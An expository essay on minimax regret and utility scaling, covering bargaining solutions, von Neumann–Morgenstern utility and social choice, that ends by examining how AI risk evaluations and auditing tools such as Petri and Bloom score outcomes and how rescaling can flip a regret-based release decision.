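Dividing regret by ceiling minus floor passes only the first test. Suppose three options have values (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4) on two objectives, each with a weight of 1. The third option has a regret of 12 − 8 = 4. The ceiling is (10, 6) and the floor is (4, 0), so the divisor is 12 and the ratio is 0.33. If the second option worsens to (7, 0), the ceiling drops to (7, 6), the divisor drops to 9, and the third option's ratio rises to 0.44. The third option then looks worse only because a competitor got worse. Wilson points out that this divisor gives the same result as standardising every objective to a range of 1 and then using ordinary regret, so that very common practice has the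 same flaw.

A rule can pass all three tests and still be affected by decoys. Suppose the running table includes a third option that scores −1 and 5. Under range-normalised regret, A has a maximum of 0.5 and B has 0.67, so A wins. If the third option's score in state 2 falls from 5 to −80, B's maximum drops to 0.1 and B wins. Neither option's relative regret has risen, as monotonicity requires, but the choice has changed because making a bad option worse lowered B's maximum regret and not A's.

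### The same device between people

Bargaining theorists faced the problem of incompatible units when they tried to compare one person's losses with another's. If each person's utility has its own unit and its own zero, a fair division should not change when someone multiplies one person's utilities by 100. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a rule with this property in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He defines a person's *relative concession* as

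(the most they could get − what they would get) / (the most they could get − what they get without agreement)

His principle of *minimax relative concession* selects the agreement that minimises the largest such fraction. This is range-normalised regret with people in place of states, except that the bottom of each person's range is their outcome without an agreement.

Suppose Ruth and Paul can share 100 euros if they agree on how to split it, and get nothing otherwise. Ruth's utility equals the number of euros she receives, and Paul's equals the square root of his. Gauthier's principle gives Ruth about 62 euros and Paul 38. Ruth then concedes 38 of a possible 100 units and Paul concedes 3.8 of a possible 10, or 38% each. If regrets were not divided by these ranges, minimising the larger regret would give Ruth about 93 euros. Multiplying Paul's utilities by 100 would then reduce her share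 to about 16 euros.

For two people in standard bargaining problems like this one, the result is the same as the solution Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. Their solution is the furthest feasible point on the line from the no-agreement point to the point where both people would get their maximum. Each person therefore gets the same fraction of their maximum possible gain.

Chernoff's objection applies here as well. If a new law caps Ruth's share at 70 euros, the most she could get falls, and her share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops from 62 to about 50, even though the law still allows the original division and rules out only some that nobody was going to choose. John Nash's older solution, which maximises the product of the two people's gains, gives Ruth about 67 euros with or without the cap. Kalai and Smorodinsky deliberately replaced this kind of independence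 with a form of monotonicity. Under this condition, if the possibilities expand so that Paul could get at least as much as before at every level of Ruth's utility, while Ruth's maximum stays the same, Paul should not end up with less.

Nash's solution doesn't depend on units or irrelevant options because it measures gains from a fixed reference point, which is rescaled along with the scores. Adding an inferior division doesn't change that point, so the kind of decoy that alters choices under range-normalised regret has no effect on either bargaining solution. A person choosing under uncertainty can get this protection only if they have an outside option whose score they know in every state.

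### What each rule tolerates

Each rule in the table below keeps its ranking if an analyst multiplies every score by the same positive number. "Yes" means the ranking of the existing options also stays the same after the change in every table of scores, and "no" means the change can alter it in at least one. For relative regret, the zero point stays fixed when the analyst adds options and all the best scores are positive. The last column corresponds to Milnor's row adjunction.

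| Rule | Same constant in every state | Different constants | Different state factors | One order-preserving curve for all states | New option that is nowhere the sole best | Any new option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal-weight average | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximin joy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
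| Relative regret | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Range-normalised regret | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

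## What utility theory does and does not guarantee

Transforming the scores nonlinearly, or rescaling them in only one state, can change a minimax-regret choice. The rule therefore needs a scoring method that rules out both changes. Utility theory provides one by deriving the scores from a person's choices between lotteries.

Before this theory, nobody had a principled way to choose a curve relating money to its value. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli discussed a gamble that pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite, yet nobody would pay an enormous sum to play. Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the money instead. In *Games and Decisions*, a survey of game theory, Luce and Raiffa (1957) object that the logarithm is only one of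 infinitely many curves that rise at a decreasing rate, and that the right one may vary from person to person.

### The theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern let the person's own choices settle the curve. They proved that if someone's preferences between lotteries are consistent in certain ways, we can attach a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are the person's utilities. The version in Luce and Raiffa rests on these assumptions:

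- *Ordering.* The person can compare any two outcomes, and preferences between outcomes or lotteries never run in a circle.
- *Reduction.* Only the final probability of each prize matters. A lottery whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries is as good as a single lottery with the same overall chances.
- *Continuity.* For every outcome, some lottery between the best outcome and the worst is exactly as good.
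- *Substitution.* Swapping a prize for its equivalent lottery makes the whole lottery neither better nor worse. Economists usually call a principle of this kind the independence axiom.
- *Monotonicity.* Of two lotteries between the best outcome and the worst, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the best.

To compare two lotteries, the proof replaces each prize with its equivalent lottery between the best and worst outcomes, as substitution allows. Reduction then simplifies each of the two to a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes. By monotonicity, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome. An outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in its equivalent lottery, so the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0.

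People can reasonably reject some of these assumptions. Reduction fails for someone who enjoys the suspense of a lottery drawn in stages. Continuity is doubtful when the worst outcome is terrible. Most people prefer a dollar to a cent and a cent to death, but some would refuse even a tiny chance of death for the extra 99 cents. Luce and Raiffa note that if continuity fails, we need several numbers to describe each outcome instead of one. Regret would also consist of several numbers, and minimax regret would need a further rule for comparing them.

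### From answers to scores

In the running table, A scores 0 and 20 in the two states and B scores 1 and 10. Suppose these scores are dollars. To find a person's utility for $10, we offer a choice between $10 for certain and a lottery that pays $20 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The person takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and the $10 if p is close to 0. The value of p at which they are indifferent between the two is the utility of $10.

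Suppose the answer is 80% for $10 and 30% for $1. The utilities of $0, $1, $10 and $20 are then 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1. (This is a very cautious person, since a 30% chance of $20 pays $6 on average and they would swap it for $1.)

| | State 1 | State 2 | Maximum regret in dollars | Maximum regret in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 (utility 0) | $20 (utility 1) | 1 | 0.3 |
| B | $1 (utility 0.3) | $10 (utility 0.8) | 10 | 0.2 |

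Minimax regret picks A when outcomes are measured in dollars and B when they are measured in utility. If the person can randomise, the probability of choosing A falls from 10/11 with dollars to 0.4 with utility.

Could a different set of utilities fit the same answers and bring back A? Let v be any other set of numbers whose expected values match the person's preferences. Because $1 is as good as a 30% chance of $20,

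v($1) = 0.3·v($20) + 0.7·v($0) = v($0) + 0.3·[v($20) − v($0)]

The same reasoning applies to every other outcome x, with its utility u(x) in place of 0.3:

v(x) = v($0) + u(x)·[v($20) − v($0)]

The theorem establishes that utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so if u and v represent the same preferences, v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Replacing u with v multiplies every regret by that same number. When a single utility function covers the outcomes in all states, the minimax-regret choice is therefore the same whether u or v is used.

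Squaring the utilities, for example, would give 0, 0.09, 0.64 and 1. This keeps the four sums in the same order but would switch the choice to A, whose maximum regret would be 0.09, compared with 0.36 for the other option. But the squared numbers don't fit the person's answers. With them, $1 has a value of 0.09 and a 30% chance of $20 has an expected value of 0.3, although the person finds the two equally good.

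The prizes at the ends of the scale don't affect the choice either. Suppose the interviewer had used a top prize of $100, and the person found $20 as good as a 50% chance of $100. All four utilities would halve, to 0, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.5, and B would still have the smaller maximum regret.

Careless answers are a more practical worry. In this table, B wins if the utilities of $1 and $10 add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1.1. Had the person said 15% for $1 instead of 30%, A would have won. Luce and Raiffa describe a check that Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee used in a 1951 experiment: predict the person's choices between new lotteries and see whether the predictions hold. The obvious test here is to offer a choice between a coin toss for $1 or $10 and a coin toss for nothing or $20. If the utilities are right, the person should take the first, since its expected utility is 0.55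 and the other's is 0.5.

### Do utility differences measure regret?

Minimax regret may give a definite answer even if utility differences don't measure regret. Herman Chernoff complained in 1954 that nobody had clearly shown that they do. A fall in utility from 5 to 3, for example, need not be as regrettable as a fall from 11 to 9. Luce and Raiffa, who quote him, list a similar idea among the common fallacies about utility. Utilities are inferred from which lotteries a person prefers, without asking whether one improvement matters more to them than another.

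Luce and Raiffa give the example of a person who is indifferent between paying $9 and taking an even chance of paying $10 or nothing. If paying nothing has utility 1 and paying $10 has utility 0, then paying $9 has utility 0.5. Paying $9 instead of $10 therefore raises utility as much as paying nothing instead of $9, but Luce and Raiffa are unwilling to conclude that saving the tenth dollar is just as enjoyable as saving the other nine.

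Minimax regret does treat the two steps as equal. Suppose this person can go without insurance, which costs $10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, or buy a policy that costs $9 either way:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Maximum regret in dollars | Maximum regret in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | −$10 | $0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Insurance | −$9 | −$9 | 9 | 0.5 |

The options tie, even though one risks wasting $9 and the other risks an extra cost of only $1. Anyone who takes regret to mean disappointment with the result will find this odd.

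The tie makes more sense given what the person said. They were indifferent between paying $9 and a gamble with the same two results as going without insurance. The only difference now is that they don't know the odds. More generally, a comparison of utility differences always corresponds to a preference between coin tosses. For example, the drop from 5 to 3 equals the drop from 11 to 9 because the person is indifferent between a coin toss for 5 or 9 and one for 3 or 11. Utility differences therefore have a meaning in terms of choices, but it concerns risk, not intensity of feeling. Savage's preference for the word "loss" over "regret" fits this reading.

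Someone could instead build a scale by asking directly which improvements matter more, and Luce and Raiffa don't object to such a theory. If the answers fixed how all differences compare, minimax regret would give a definite result on that scale too, but the result might be different. The cautious person in the dollar example could well say that going from $10 to $20 matters more than going from nothing to $1, which would favour A, while their lottery answers favour B. Utility theory doesn't determine which scale to use. The lottery scale seems better for one person deciding under uncertainty, because attitudes to risk are relevant to the decision. The case for the direct scale is stronger for a government that thinks of regret as harm it may have to compensate for.

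Chernoff also complained that a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a large one in another. This happened when adding an option scoring 15 and 0 to the running table switched the choice from A to B. If those scores are utilities, the person would much rather have a coin toss between A's outcomes than one between B's. With only two options and two states, minimax regret always chooses the option whose coin toss the person prefers, because it chooses the one with the higher equal-weight average. Once a third option has the best score in some state, the coin-toss interpretation still gives each regret a meaning but no longer justifies looking only at the largest regret.

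### Why not expected utility throughout?

Someone who scores outcomes by von Neumann–Morgenstern utility already accepts maximising expected utility when the probabilities are known. It may seem arbitrary to use a different rule when the probabilities are unknown. If two prizes are equally good, swapping one for the other shouldn't matter, whether winning depends on a roulette wheel or the weather. Savage developed axioms based on similar reasoning in his 1954 book. He proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if they assigned probabilities to the states and maximised expected utility, so they don't need minimax regret.

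But someone can accept the independence axiom for lotteries without accepting all of Savage's axioms. Minimax regret even satisfies an independence axiom for choices under uncertainty. Puppe and Schlag use this axiom, which covers decisions that count only with some probability, and Luce and Raiffa credit a version of it to the statistician Herman Rubin. Like column linearity, it rules out switching options just because a bonus has changed which state is the bad one. Luce and Raiffa suspect that most people who didn't know the axiom would find such cases hard, and that those who did would accept it and use it to decide.

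Luce and Raiffa state a theorem that any rule satisfying Rubin's axiom and six other conditions chooses only options that maximise expected utility under some fixed probabilities for the states. If the rule also ignores how the states are labelled, those probabilities must be equal, so the rule is the equal-weight average. Minimax regret can disagree with expected utility because it violates one of the conditions, that adding options must not turn a rejected option into the chosen one. The argument for expected utility therefore succeeds against people who accept that condition, and Luce and Raiffa are sympathetic to it. Stoye treats violations of this kind as a sign that a person lacks definite probabilities.

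A person can have utilities for outcomes without having probabilities for the events that produce them. Luce and Raiffa borrow an example from Savage about a man making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. A farmer who knows that such an egg is rotten 0.8% of the time can treat breaking it into the bowl as a lottery with a 99.2% chance of a six-egg omelette. A city boy looking at an unusually large, speckled brown egg has no idea how likely it is to be rotten. Both can rank lotteries with stated odds, so both have utilities, but only the farmer has a probability for the egg.

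A critic could ask the city boy whether he would rather win a prize if the egg is rotten or have a 1% chance of winning it, then a 2% chance, and so on. If he can always answer consistently, he has a probability that the egg is rotten. Minimax regret is therefore most suitable for people who can answer every question about lotteries with given odds but can't, or won't, answer this one, which requires them to supply the odds themselves. That position is narrow but coherent.

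A person can also take a position between expected utility and minimax regret by using *minimax expected regret*, the rule that Halpern and Leung generalise with their weights. It gives every distribution on the person's list equal weight. It matches expected utility if the list contains only one distribution, and minimax regret if the list contains all of them. Suppose the cautious person in the dollar example believes only that state 1 has a probability between 20% and 50%. A's expected regret is then at most 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and B's is at most 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The rule picks A, although plain minimax regret on the same utilities picks B.

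### When each state has its own scale

So far, one utility function has covered both states. An interviewer might instead ask about each state separately. Suppose the person stays healthy in state 1 and falls seriously ill in state 2. The interviewer asks them to compare sums of money with chances of winning $20, first imagining that they are healthy and then that they are ill. They give the same answers both times, so the utilities of $0, $1, $10 and $20 are 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1 in each state.

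The person's answers do not determine which option has the smaller maximum regret, because every answer compared outcomes within one state. The person would have given the same answers if money mattered twice as much to them when ill, or half as much. The uniqueness clause now applies to each state separately, which leaves the state factors k(1) and k(2) undetermined. A's maximum regret is 0.3·k(1) and B's is 0.2·k(2), so minimax regret selects A if k(2) is more than 1.5 times k(1).

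This gap remains even if we assume that the person ranks lotteries the same way in every state. An axiom in *Maximin Safety* called monotonicity implies this assumption. For each state, we compare getting the first option's result from that state in every state with getting the second option's result in every state. If the first is at least as good in all of these comparisons, the first option must rank at least as high. The utilities in different states must then agree up to a multiplier and a constant, but the multiplier can still vary. The healthy and ill answers already agree in this way, and they fit any ratio between k(1) and k(2).

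Assuming *state-independent utility* does close the gap: an outcome then has the same utility in every state. Minimax regret needs slightly less, because a constant added to all the utilities in a state cancels when regret is calculated. If lottery preferences are the same in every state, it is enough for one utility difference, such as that between nothing and $20, to be the same in every state. The symmetry axiom introduces this assumption indirectly by requiring equal state factors.

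The assumption may be false for money and illness. We could describe the outcomes more fully, as "$20 while ill" and "$20 while healthy", but then no outcome occurs in both states, so we have no utility to hold constant between them. Luce and Raiffa recommend fuller descriptions for a mountaineer who prefers life to death but prefers a dangerous climb to staying safely at home. They suggest that the outcome of a successful climb includes the thrill as well as survival. Fuller descriptions make the utilities more accurate but make states harder to compare.

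The interviewer can avoid the assumption by asking a question that spans both states: if the probability of staying healthy were q, at what q would A and B be equally good? At that point B's expected advantage in state 1 equals A's in state 2, so

q·0.3·k(1) = (1 − q)·0.2·k(2)

An answer of 40% means that the factors are equal, so B remains the choice. An answer of 60% means that k(2) is 2.25 times k(1), so B's maximum regret rises to 0.45 on a scale where A's is 0.3, and A becomes the choice. The choice switches at an answer of 50%. Puppe and Schlag assume that the decision-maker can rank lotteries whose prizes come from different states, which gives them a single utility function.

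With this method, a person who can't assign a probability to falling ill has to imagine being told one. They don't have to believe the figure, but many people may find this exercise difficult. Their ordinary choices can't replace it, because those choices don't separate a state's scale from its probability.

### People in place of states

Social choice theorists have worked out what a planner needs to know to compare policies that affect several people. Each person takes the place of a state, and the planner must combine their utilities into one ranking. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) uses a framework developed by Amartya Sen to classify what the planner knows by which changes of utility scale must leave the ranking unchanged. The more changes that must leave it unchanged, the less information the planner can use.

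| What the planner can compare between people | Changes that must not matter | A rule that survives them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Dictatorship |
| Gains and losses only | One multiplier, separate constants | Utilitarianism |
| Levels only | One increasing curve for everyone | Leximin |
| Gains, losses and levels | One multiplier and one constant | Utilitarianism or leximin, among others |

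Utilitarianism ranks policies by the sum of everyone's utilities. *Leximin* ranks them by how well off the worst-off person is, and breaks ties by how well off the second worst-off person is, then the third, and so on.

Minimax regret belongs in the second row because it requires comparing people's gains in utility but not their levels. The running table can be read as two policies affecting two people. Under policy A, the first person falls 1 unit short of the best they could have had. Under policy B, the second person falls 10 short. The planner picks A whether the first person is destitute or made rich by adding a constant of 100 to their utility. Minimax regret is therefore also open to the objection that critics such as John Rawls and Sen raise against utilitarianism, that it ignores how utility is distributed. D'Aspremont and Gevers trace this problem in utilitarianism to the requirement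 that adding a separate constant to each person's utility must not matter.

With only gains comparable, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies three further conditions:

- If nobody is worse off under a policy and somebody is better off, it ranks higher.
- It doesn't matter which person has which utilities.
- The ranking of two policies depends only on the utilities under those two.

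The proof is adapted from Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty, where the corresponding rule is the equal-weight average. The result again does not apply to minimax regret, because that rule depends on the menu and so violates the third condition. Minimax regret also violates the first condition in some ties, as it does with states, but Savage's tie-breaking principle deals with those.

Being able to compare levels as well would let the planner use more rules, but not necessarily better ones. D'Aspremont and Gevers left open which rules are possible in the fourth row. Maskin showed in 1978 that utilitarianism is again the only possible rule if small changes in utility can't cause sudden reversals and people who are indifferent between all the policies have no influence. Roberts argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006) that even with both kinds of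 comparison, the possible rules must ignore a range of concerns about distribution.

A further result in d'Aspremont and Gevers also applies to relative regret, the version that divides regret by the best available score. Suppose a rule's choices must stay the same when each person's utilities are multiplied by a different number, and when the same constant is added to everyone's. Then its choices must also stay the same when a different constant is added to each person's. For example, adding 4 to one person's utilities and 9 to another's is equivalent to dividing the first person's by 4 and the second's by 9, adding 1 to everyone's, and multiplying back by 4 and 9. Each step is a permitted change, so the combination is too. A common zero therefore gives no extra information if the planner can place it anywhere, which is why relative regret needs a zero fixed by something outside the scores,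 such as an outside option.

Comparing different people's gains is harder than comparing one person's gains in different states, because one person can at least consider both states and say at what odds they would trade a gain in one for a gain in the other. Luce and Raiffa imagine two men who can exchange only lengths and angles, each with a measuring stick marked in his own units. The second man can build an object from the first man's plans with the right shape, but it will be the right size only if the sticks happen to match. If the men could meet, they could both measure the same hand or trouser leg to compare units. For utility, nobody has found an object that both people can measure. Setting each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0 doesn't solve the problem. If a rich man and a poor man could each win or lose a dollar in a bet, this scaling would treat the dollar as worth the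 same to both.

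## Scoring schemes in AI risk evaluations

People who assess the risks of AI systems also have to score outcomes, and most use a scale that they or a standards body drew up. They rarely derive the scores by asking people to choose between lotteries. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of the field, safety standards define the level of a risk as some combination of the severity and likelihood of its consequences, which leaves much to the assessor's judgment.

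### Who assigns the numbers

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors, preferably in a team, write scenarios in which an AI system causes harm. They give each scenario a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8, and a fixed table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. When several scenarios concern the same aspect of the system, assessors use the highest risk level to represent them all.

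The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, or at comparable damage of other kinds. Wisakanto and colleagues built these thresholds by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55, 89 and 144) and rounding the results, so the ratio between consecutive thresholds increases up the scale. Each likelihood level from 1 to 8 covers a tenfold range of odds.

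The risk levels roughly follow the logarithm of expected deaths, with some irregularities near the top. If we take every band at its lower limit, a 1-in-10 chance of 3.5 million deaths gets a 9 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 500 million deaths gets an 8, even though the second risk has more expected deaths (500,000 versus 350,000). A 1-in-10 chance of 500 million deaths also gets a 9, because that is the highest level on the scale.

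Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, write for companies that use AI and suggest a formula:

Risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness/5)

Experts rate each of the three quantities from 1 to 5. To make these ratings less subjective, Murphy and Matthews provide a list of 64 observable factors. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one point for each factor that applies. If a system holds very sensitive and very valuable data on many users, three factors apply, so the impact of a leak is rated at least 4. A control rating of 5 reduces the risk to zero, however large the impact.

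Multiplying ratings to get a risk score is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a provider that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a score between 1 and 64.

In other evaluations, an AI model assigns the numbers. Anthropic's tool Petri uses one model, the auditor, to play users and simulate software tools in conversations with the model under test. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcripts and gives a grade from 1 to 10 on each of the 36 dimensions listed in *Scorer*, a page of Petri's documentation. The dimensions range from helping terrorists to using the wrong syntax when calling a tool. A high grade is bad on most dimensions but good on a few, such as "admirable". Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

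For the launch described in *Petri* (2025), Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 sets of instructions. The same five models served as auditors and judges, in every combination, so each tested model received 2,775 scores on each dimension. Anthropic averaged these scores and charted the results on a scale from 0 to 1, warning that they are meaningful mainly relative to each other.

A related tool, Bloom, focuses on one behaviour at a time. Its judge also grades conversations from 1 to 10, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, which describes a recent version. Anthropic then reports the share of conversations graded 7 or higher.

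We know of no published AI risk evaluation that applies minimax regret to scores like these. The closest work uses a different kind of score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the minimax-regret rule, but for a decision-maker who has already specified a welfare function. In climate research, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the rule to choose a policy across 100 states representing different model structures. It measures welfare in the same way, and on the same scale, in every state.

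Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest risk level. A developer who chose the option whose highest risk level was lowest would be following a version of maximin. This resembles minimax regret only superficially, because a risk level measures how bad a scenario is without comparing the option with others.

The following case is therefore invented. It shows what would happen if a developer did apply minimax regret to a severity scale.

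### A release decision on five levels

A developer can release a new model to everyone, release it in stages to vetted customers first, or withhold it. The evaluators sort the possible outcomes into five levels:

- L1: catastrophe
- L2: serious harm
- L3: no significant effect
- L4: moderate benefit
- L5: large benefit

They don't know how well the model's safeguards will work, and they expect these outcomes:

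| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards leak | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | L5 | L2 | L1 |
| Staged release | L4 | L3 | L2 |
| Withhold | L3 | L3 | L3 |

Three evaluators agree on every entry in this table and on the order of the levels, but they score the levels differently. Minimax regret gives each of them a different recommendation:

| Scores for L1 to L5 | Maximum regret: release | Maximum regret: staged | Maximum regret: withhold | Choice |
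|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Staged release |
| −1000, −20, 0, 5, 10 | 1000 | 20 | 10 | Withhold |
| −40, −10, 0, 20, 100 | 40 | 80 | 100 | Release |

None of the three sets of scores is absurd. Most people would score the outcomes 1 to 5 without thinking about the distances between them. The second evaluator fears harm and expects little benefit from the model, while the third thinks its benefits could be enormous. An equal-weight average wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it rates staged release and withholding equally on the first set of scores and agrees with minimax regret on the other two. Maximin picks withholding on all three sets.

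To see what drives the choice, write g₁ for the gap between L1 and L2, g₂ for the gap between L2 and L3, and so on up to g₄. The best available level is L5 if the safeguards hold and L3 otherwise, so the regrets are:

| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards leak | Safeguards fail | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | g₂ | g₁ + g₂ | g₁ + g₂ |
| Staged release | g₄ | 0 | g₂ | the larger of g₂ and g₄ |
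| Withhold | g₃ + g₄ | 0 | 0 | g₃ + g₄ |

The order of the levels alone doesn't settle any of the three comparisons, because no option's runs of gaps all lie inside another's.

Minimax regret selects release exactly when g₄ exceeds g₁ + g₂. The maximum regret is g₁ + g₂ for release and the larger of g₂ and g₄ for staged release. Since g₁ + g₂ can't be less than g₂, release has the smaller maximum regret only if g₁ + g₂ is less than g₄. In that case g₁ + g₂ is also less than g₃ + g₄, the maximum regret for withholding.

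By the same reasoning, withholding has a smaller maximum regret than staged release exactly when g₃ + g₄ is less than g₂. In that case g₃ + g₄ is also less than g₁ + g₂, so withholding has a smaller maximum regret than release too and is the minimax-regret choice.

These two conditions can't both be true, since one requires g₄ to be larger than g₂ and the other requires it to be smaller. If neither is true, staged release wins, unless one of the comparisons is exactly equal, which produces a tie.

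The evaluators can therefore put their scores aside and answer two questions:

1. Is the step from moderate to large benefit bigger than the whole distance from catastrophe to no significant effect? If so, release.
2. Is the step from serious harm to no significant effect bigger than the whole distance from there to large benefit? If so, withhold.

If the answer to both questions is no, the recommendation is staged release. Someone who finds distances between outcomes hard to think about can compare gambles with even odds instead. The first answer is yes if they would rather toss a coin between large benefit and catastrophe than between moderate benefit and no significant effect. The second is yes if they would choose no significant effect for certain over a coin toss between large benefit and serious harm.

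Most people can probably answer the first question at once. The second is harder, and it is where the evaluators should spend their time.

The score of catastrophe has no effect on the choice between staged release and withholding, though evaluators might be tempted to focus on it because it seems the most important number on the scale. It affects only g₁, which appears only in the maximum regret of release. The second evaluator, who scores catastrophe at −1000, would still withhold the model if that score were −21 or minus a billion. This evaluator withholds the model because serious harm, at −20, is further from zero than large benefit, at 10. If serious harm scored −8 instead, the evaluator would choose staged release, even with catastrophe still at −1000.

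This depends on the table, in which staged release never leads to catastrophe. The evaluators could be wrong about that. If staged release led to L1 when the safeguards fail, its maximum regret would be the larger of g₄ and g₁ + g₂, and a bad enough score for catastrophe would then rule it out as well. An evaluator who feels that the −1000 should count for more may actually doubt an entry in the table, and changing the scores would not correct that entry.

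### What common operations do to the choice

Evaluators seldom use raw levels unchanged. The next table starts from the scores 1 to 5, which favour staged release, and applies some common operations one at a time.

| Operation | Release | Staged | Withhold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel 1–5 as 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 25 | 50 | Staged release |
| Powers of ten, with 5 as the best level | 990 | 90,000 | 99,000 | Release |
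| Powers of ten, with 5 as the worst level | 99,000 | 9,000 | 990 | Withhold |
| Cap the scores at 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Tie: staged, withhold |
| Merge the levels into low, middle and high | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
| Grade benefits out of 10 and harms out of 100 | 100 | 50 | 10 | Withhold |
| Multiply by state likelihoods of 5, 3 and 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Release |

Linear rescaling is harmless, but it must come after any other calculation. Rescaling before multiplying can change the ranking of risks, because a product depends on where zero lies on each scale. Suppose one risk has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2, and another has 3 and 3. Their products are 10 and 9. If the evaluators first rescale the impacts from 1–5 to 0–100, the products become 5 × 25 = 125 and 3 × 50 = 150, and the second risk ranks higher.

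*Powers of ten* stretch the high-numbered end of the scale. This gives catastrophe far more weight on most severity scales, where 5 is the worst level, and gives large benefits far more weight where 5 is the best. Replacing severity levels with the quantities behind them has a similar effect. On the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, the top two steps are the same size in level numbers, but the higher one is more than 140 times as large when measured by the difference in deaths between thresholds.

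*Caps and flattening curves* shrink distances at one end. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, rate the likelihood L and the impact I of AI failures from 0 to 5, then replace the product L × I with

1 − exp(−k·L·I)

The constant k controls how sharply the curve bends, and organisations can adjust it to suit their appetite for risk. Muhammad and colleagues recommend the formula partly because it preserves the rank order of severities, but minimax regret also depends on the size of the differences between scores. The curve flattens as it rises, so it compresses the differences between high risks, although Muhammad and colleagues write that it amplifies high risks more than low ones.

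They suggest a k of 4 or 5 for strict settings. With products running up to 25, that would give every non-zero product a score of at least 0.98, so we assume here that the product is first divided by 25. Take two options whose products depend on the state:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Maximum regret on the products | With k = 1 | With k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25 | 5 | 10 | 0.181 | 0.072 |
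| Q | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0.148 | 0.247 |

Because lower risk is better, an option's regret is its figure minus the lowest in the column. Minimax regret picks Q on the raw products and when k is 1, but P when k is 4. An organisation that raised k from 1 to 4 to show that it takes high risks seriously would therefore switch from Q to P, which has the highest risk in the table.

Rounding scores can distort a minimax-regret choice as much as applying a curve to them. In the release case, merging five levels into three removed every difference between the options. Less drastic rounding can also change the choice when two maximum regrets are close. If L1 to L5 score 0, 2.6, 5.4, 6.6 and 8.0, withholding has a maximum regret of 2.6 and staged release has 2.8. Rounding the scores to 0, 3, 5, 7 and 8 changes the maximum regrets to 3 and 2, so the choice switches from withholding to staged release.

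Any banded scale rounds outcomes before regret is calculated. In Wisakanto and colleagues' scheme, scenarios with 4 million and 400 million deaths both have severity 5, so choosing the worse one would produce no measured regret.

A cut-off rounds every grade to one of two values. Suppose one model gets a grade of 6 in all ten conversations, while another gets a 7 in two and a 1 in the other eight. The share of grades at or above 7 is 0% for the first model and 20% for the second, so the second looks worse. Their average grades are 6 and 2.2, so the first looks worse on that measure. Anthropic notes that Bloom can report either figure.

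### Separate rubrics and likelihoods

When one team scores benefits and another scores harms, their scores have no common unit. In the release case, only benefits are at stake if the safeguards hold, and only harms if they leak or fail, so separate rubrics can multiply the scores in different states by different factors. Suppose all steps on the original scale are equal, and rescaling makes one step of benefit count as much as b steps of harm. The maximum regrets are then 2 for release, the larger of b and 1 for staged release, and 2b for withholding. Staged release has the smallest maximum regret when b is between 0.5 and 2. Grading benefits out of 10 and harms out of 100 makes b equal to 0.1, which is why the choice switched to withholding.

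If some state offered a benefit under one option and a harm under another, separate rubrics would put a kink in the scale at L3 for every state. This would be a change of gaps rather than a state factor. In either case, the evaluators would need to compare a step of benefit with a step of harm.

Petri's judge grades models on 36 dimensions, and the same problem arises with each. Suppose a developer is choosing between two models and treats the dimensions as states. The first model scores 2 for helping terrorists and 6 for broken tool syntax, and the second scores 4 and 1. The first model's maximum regret is 5, from the syntax errors, and the second's is 2, from helping terrorists, so minimax regret would pick the second. Anthropic's advice to read the scores relative to each other is sound for comparing models on one dimension, but it doesn't justify weighing a point on one dimension against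 a point on another.

In Anthropic's test, every judge graded every model. When the grades are averaged within a single dimension, a judge that gives every model half a point too much therefore leaves the differences between models unchanged. A judge that spreads its grades widely has more influence on the average than one that keeps close to the middle. Anthropic also found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. This bias does change the differences between models, because it raises or lowers the scores of only some of them.

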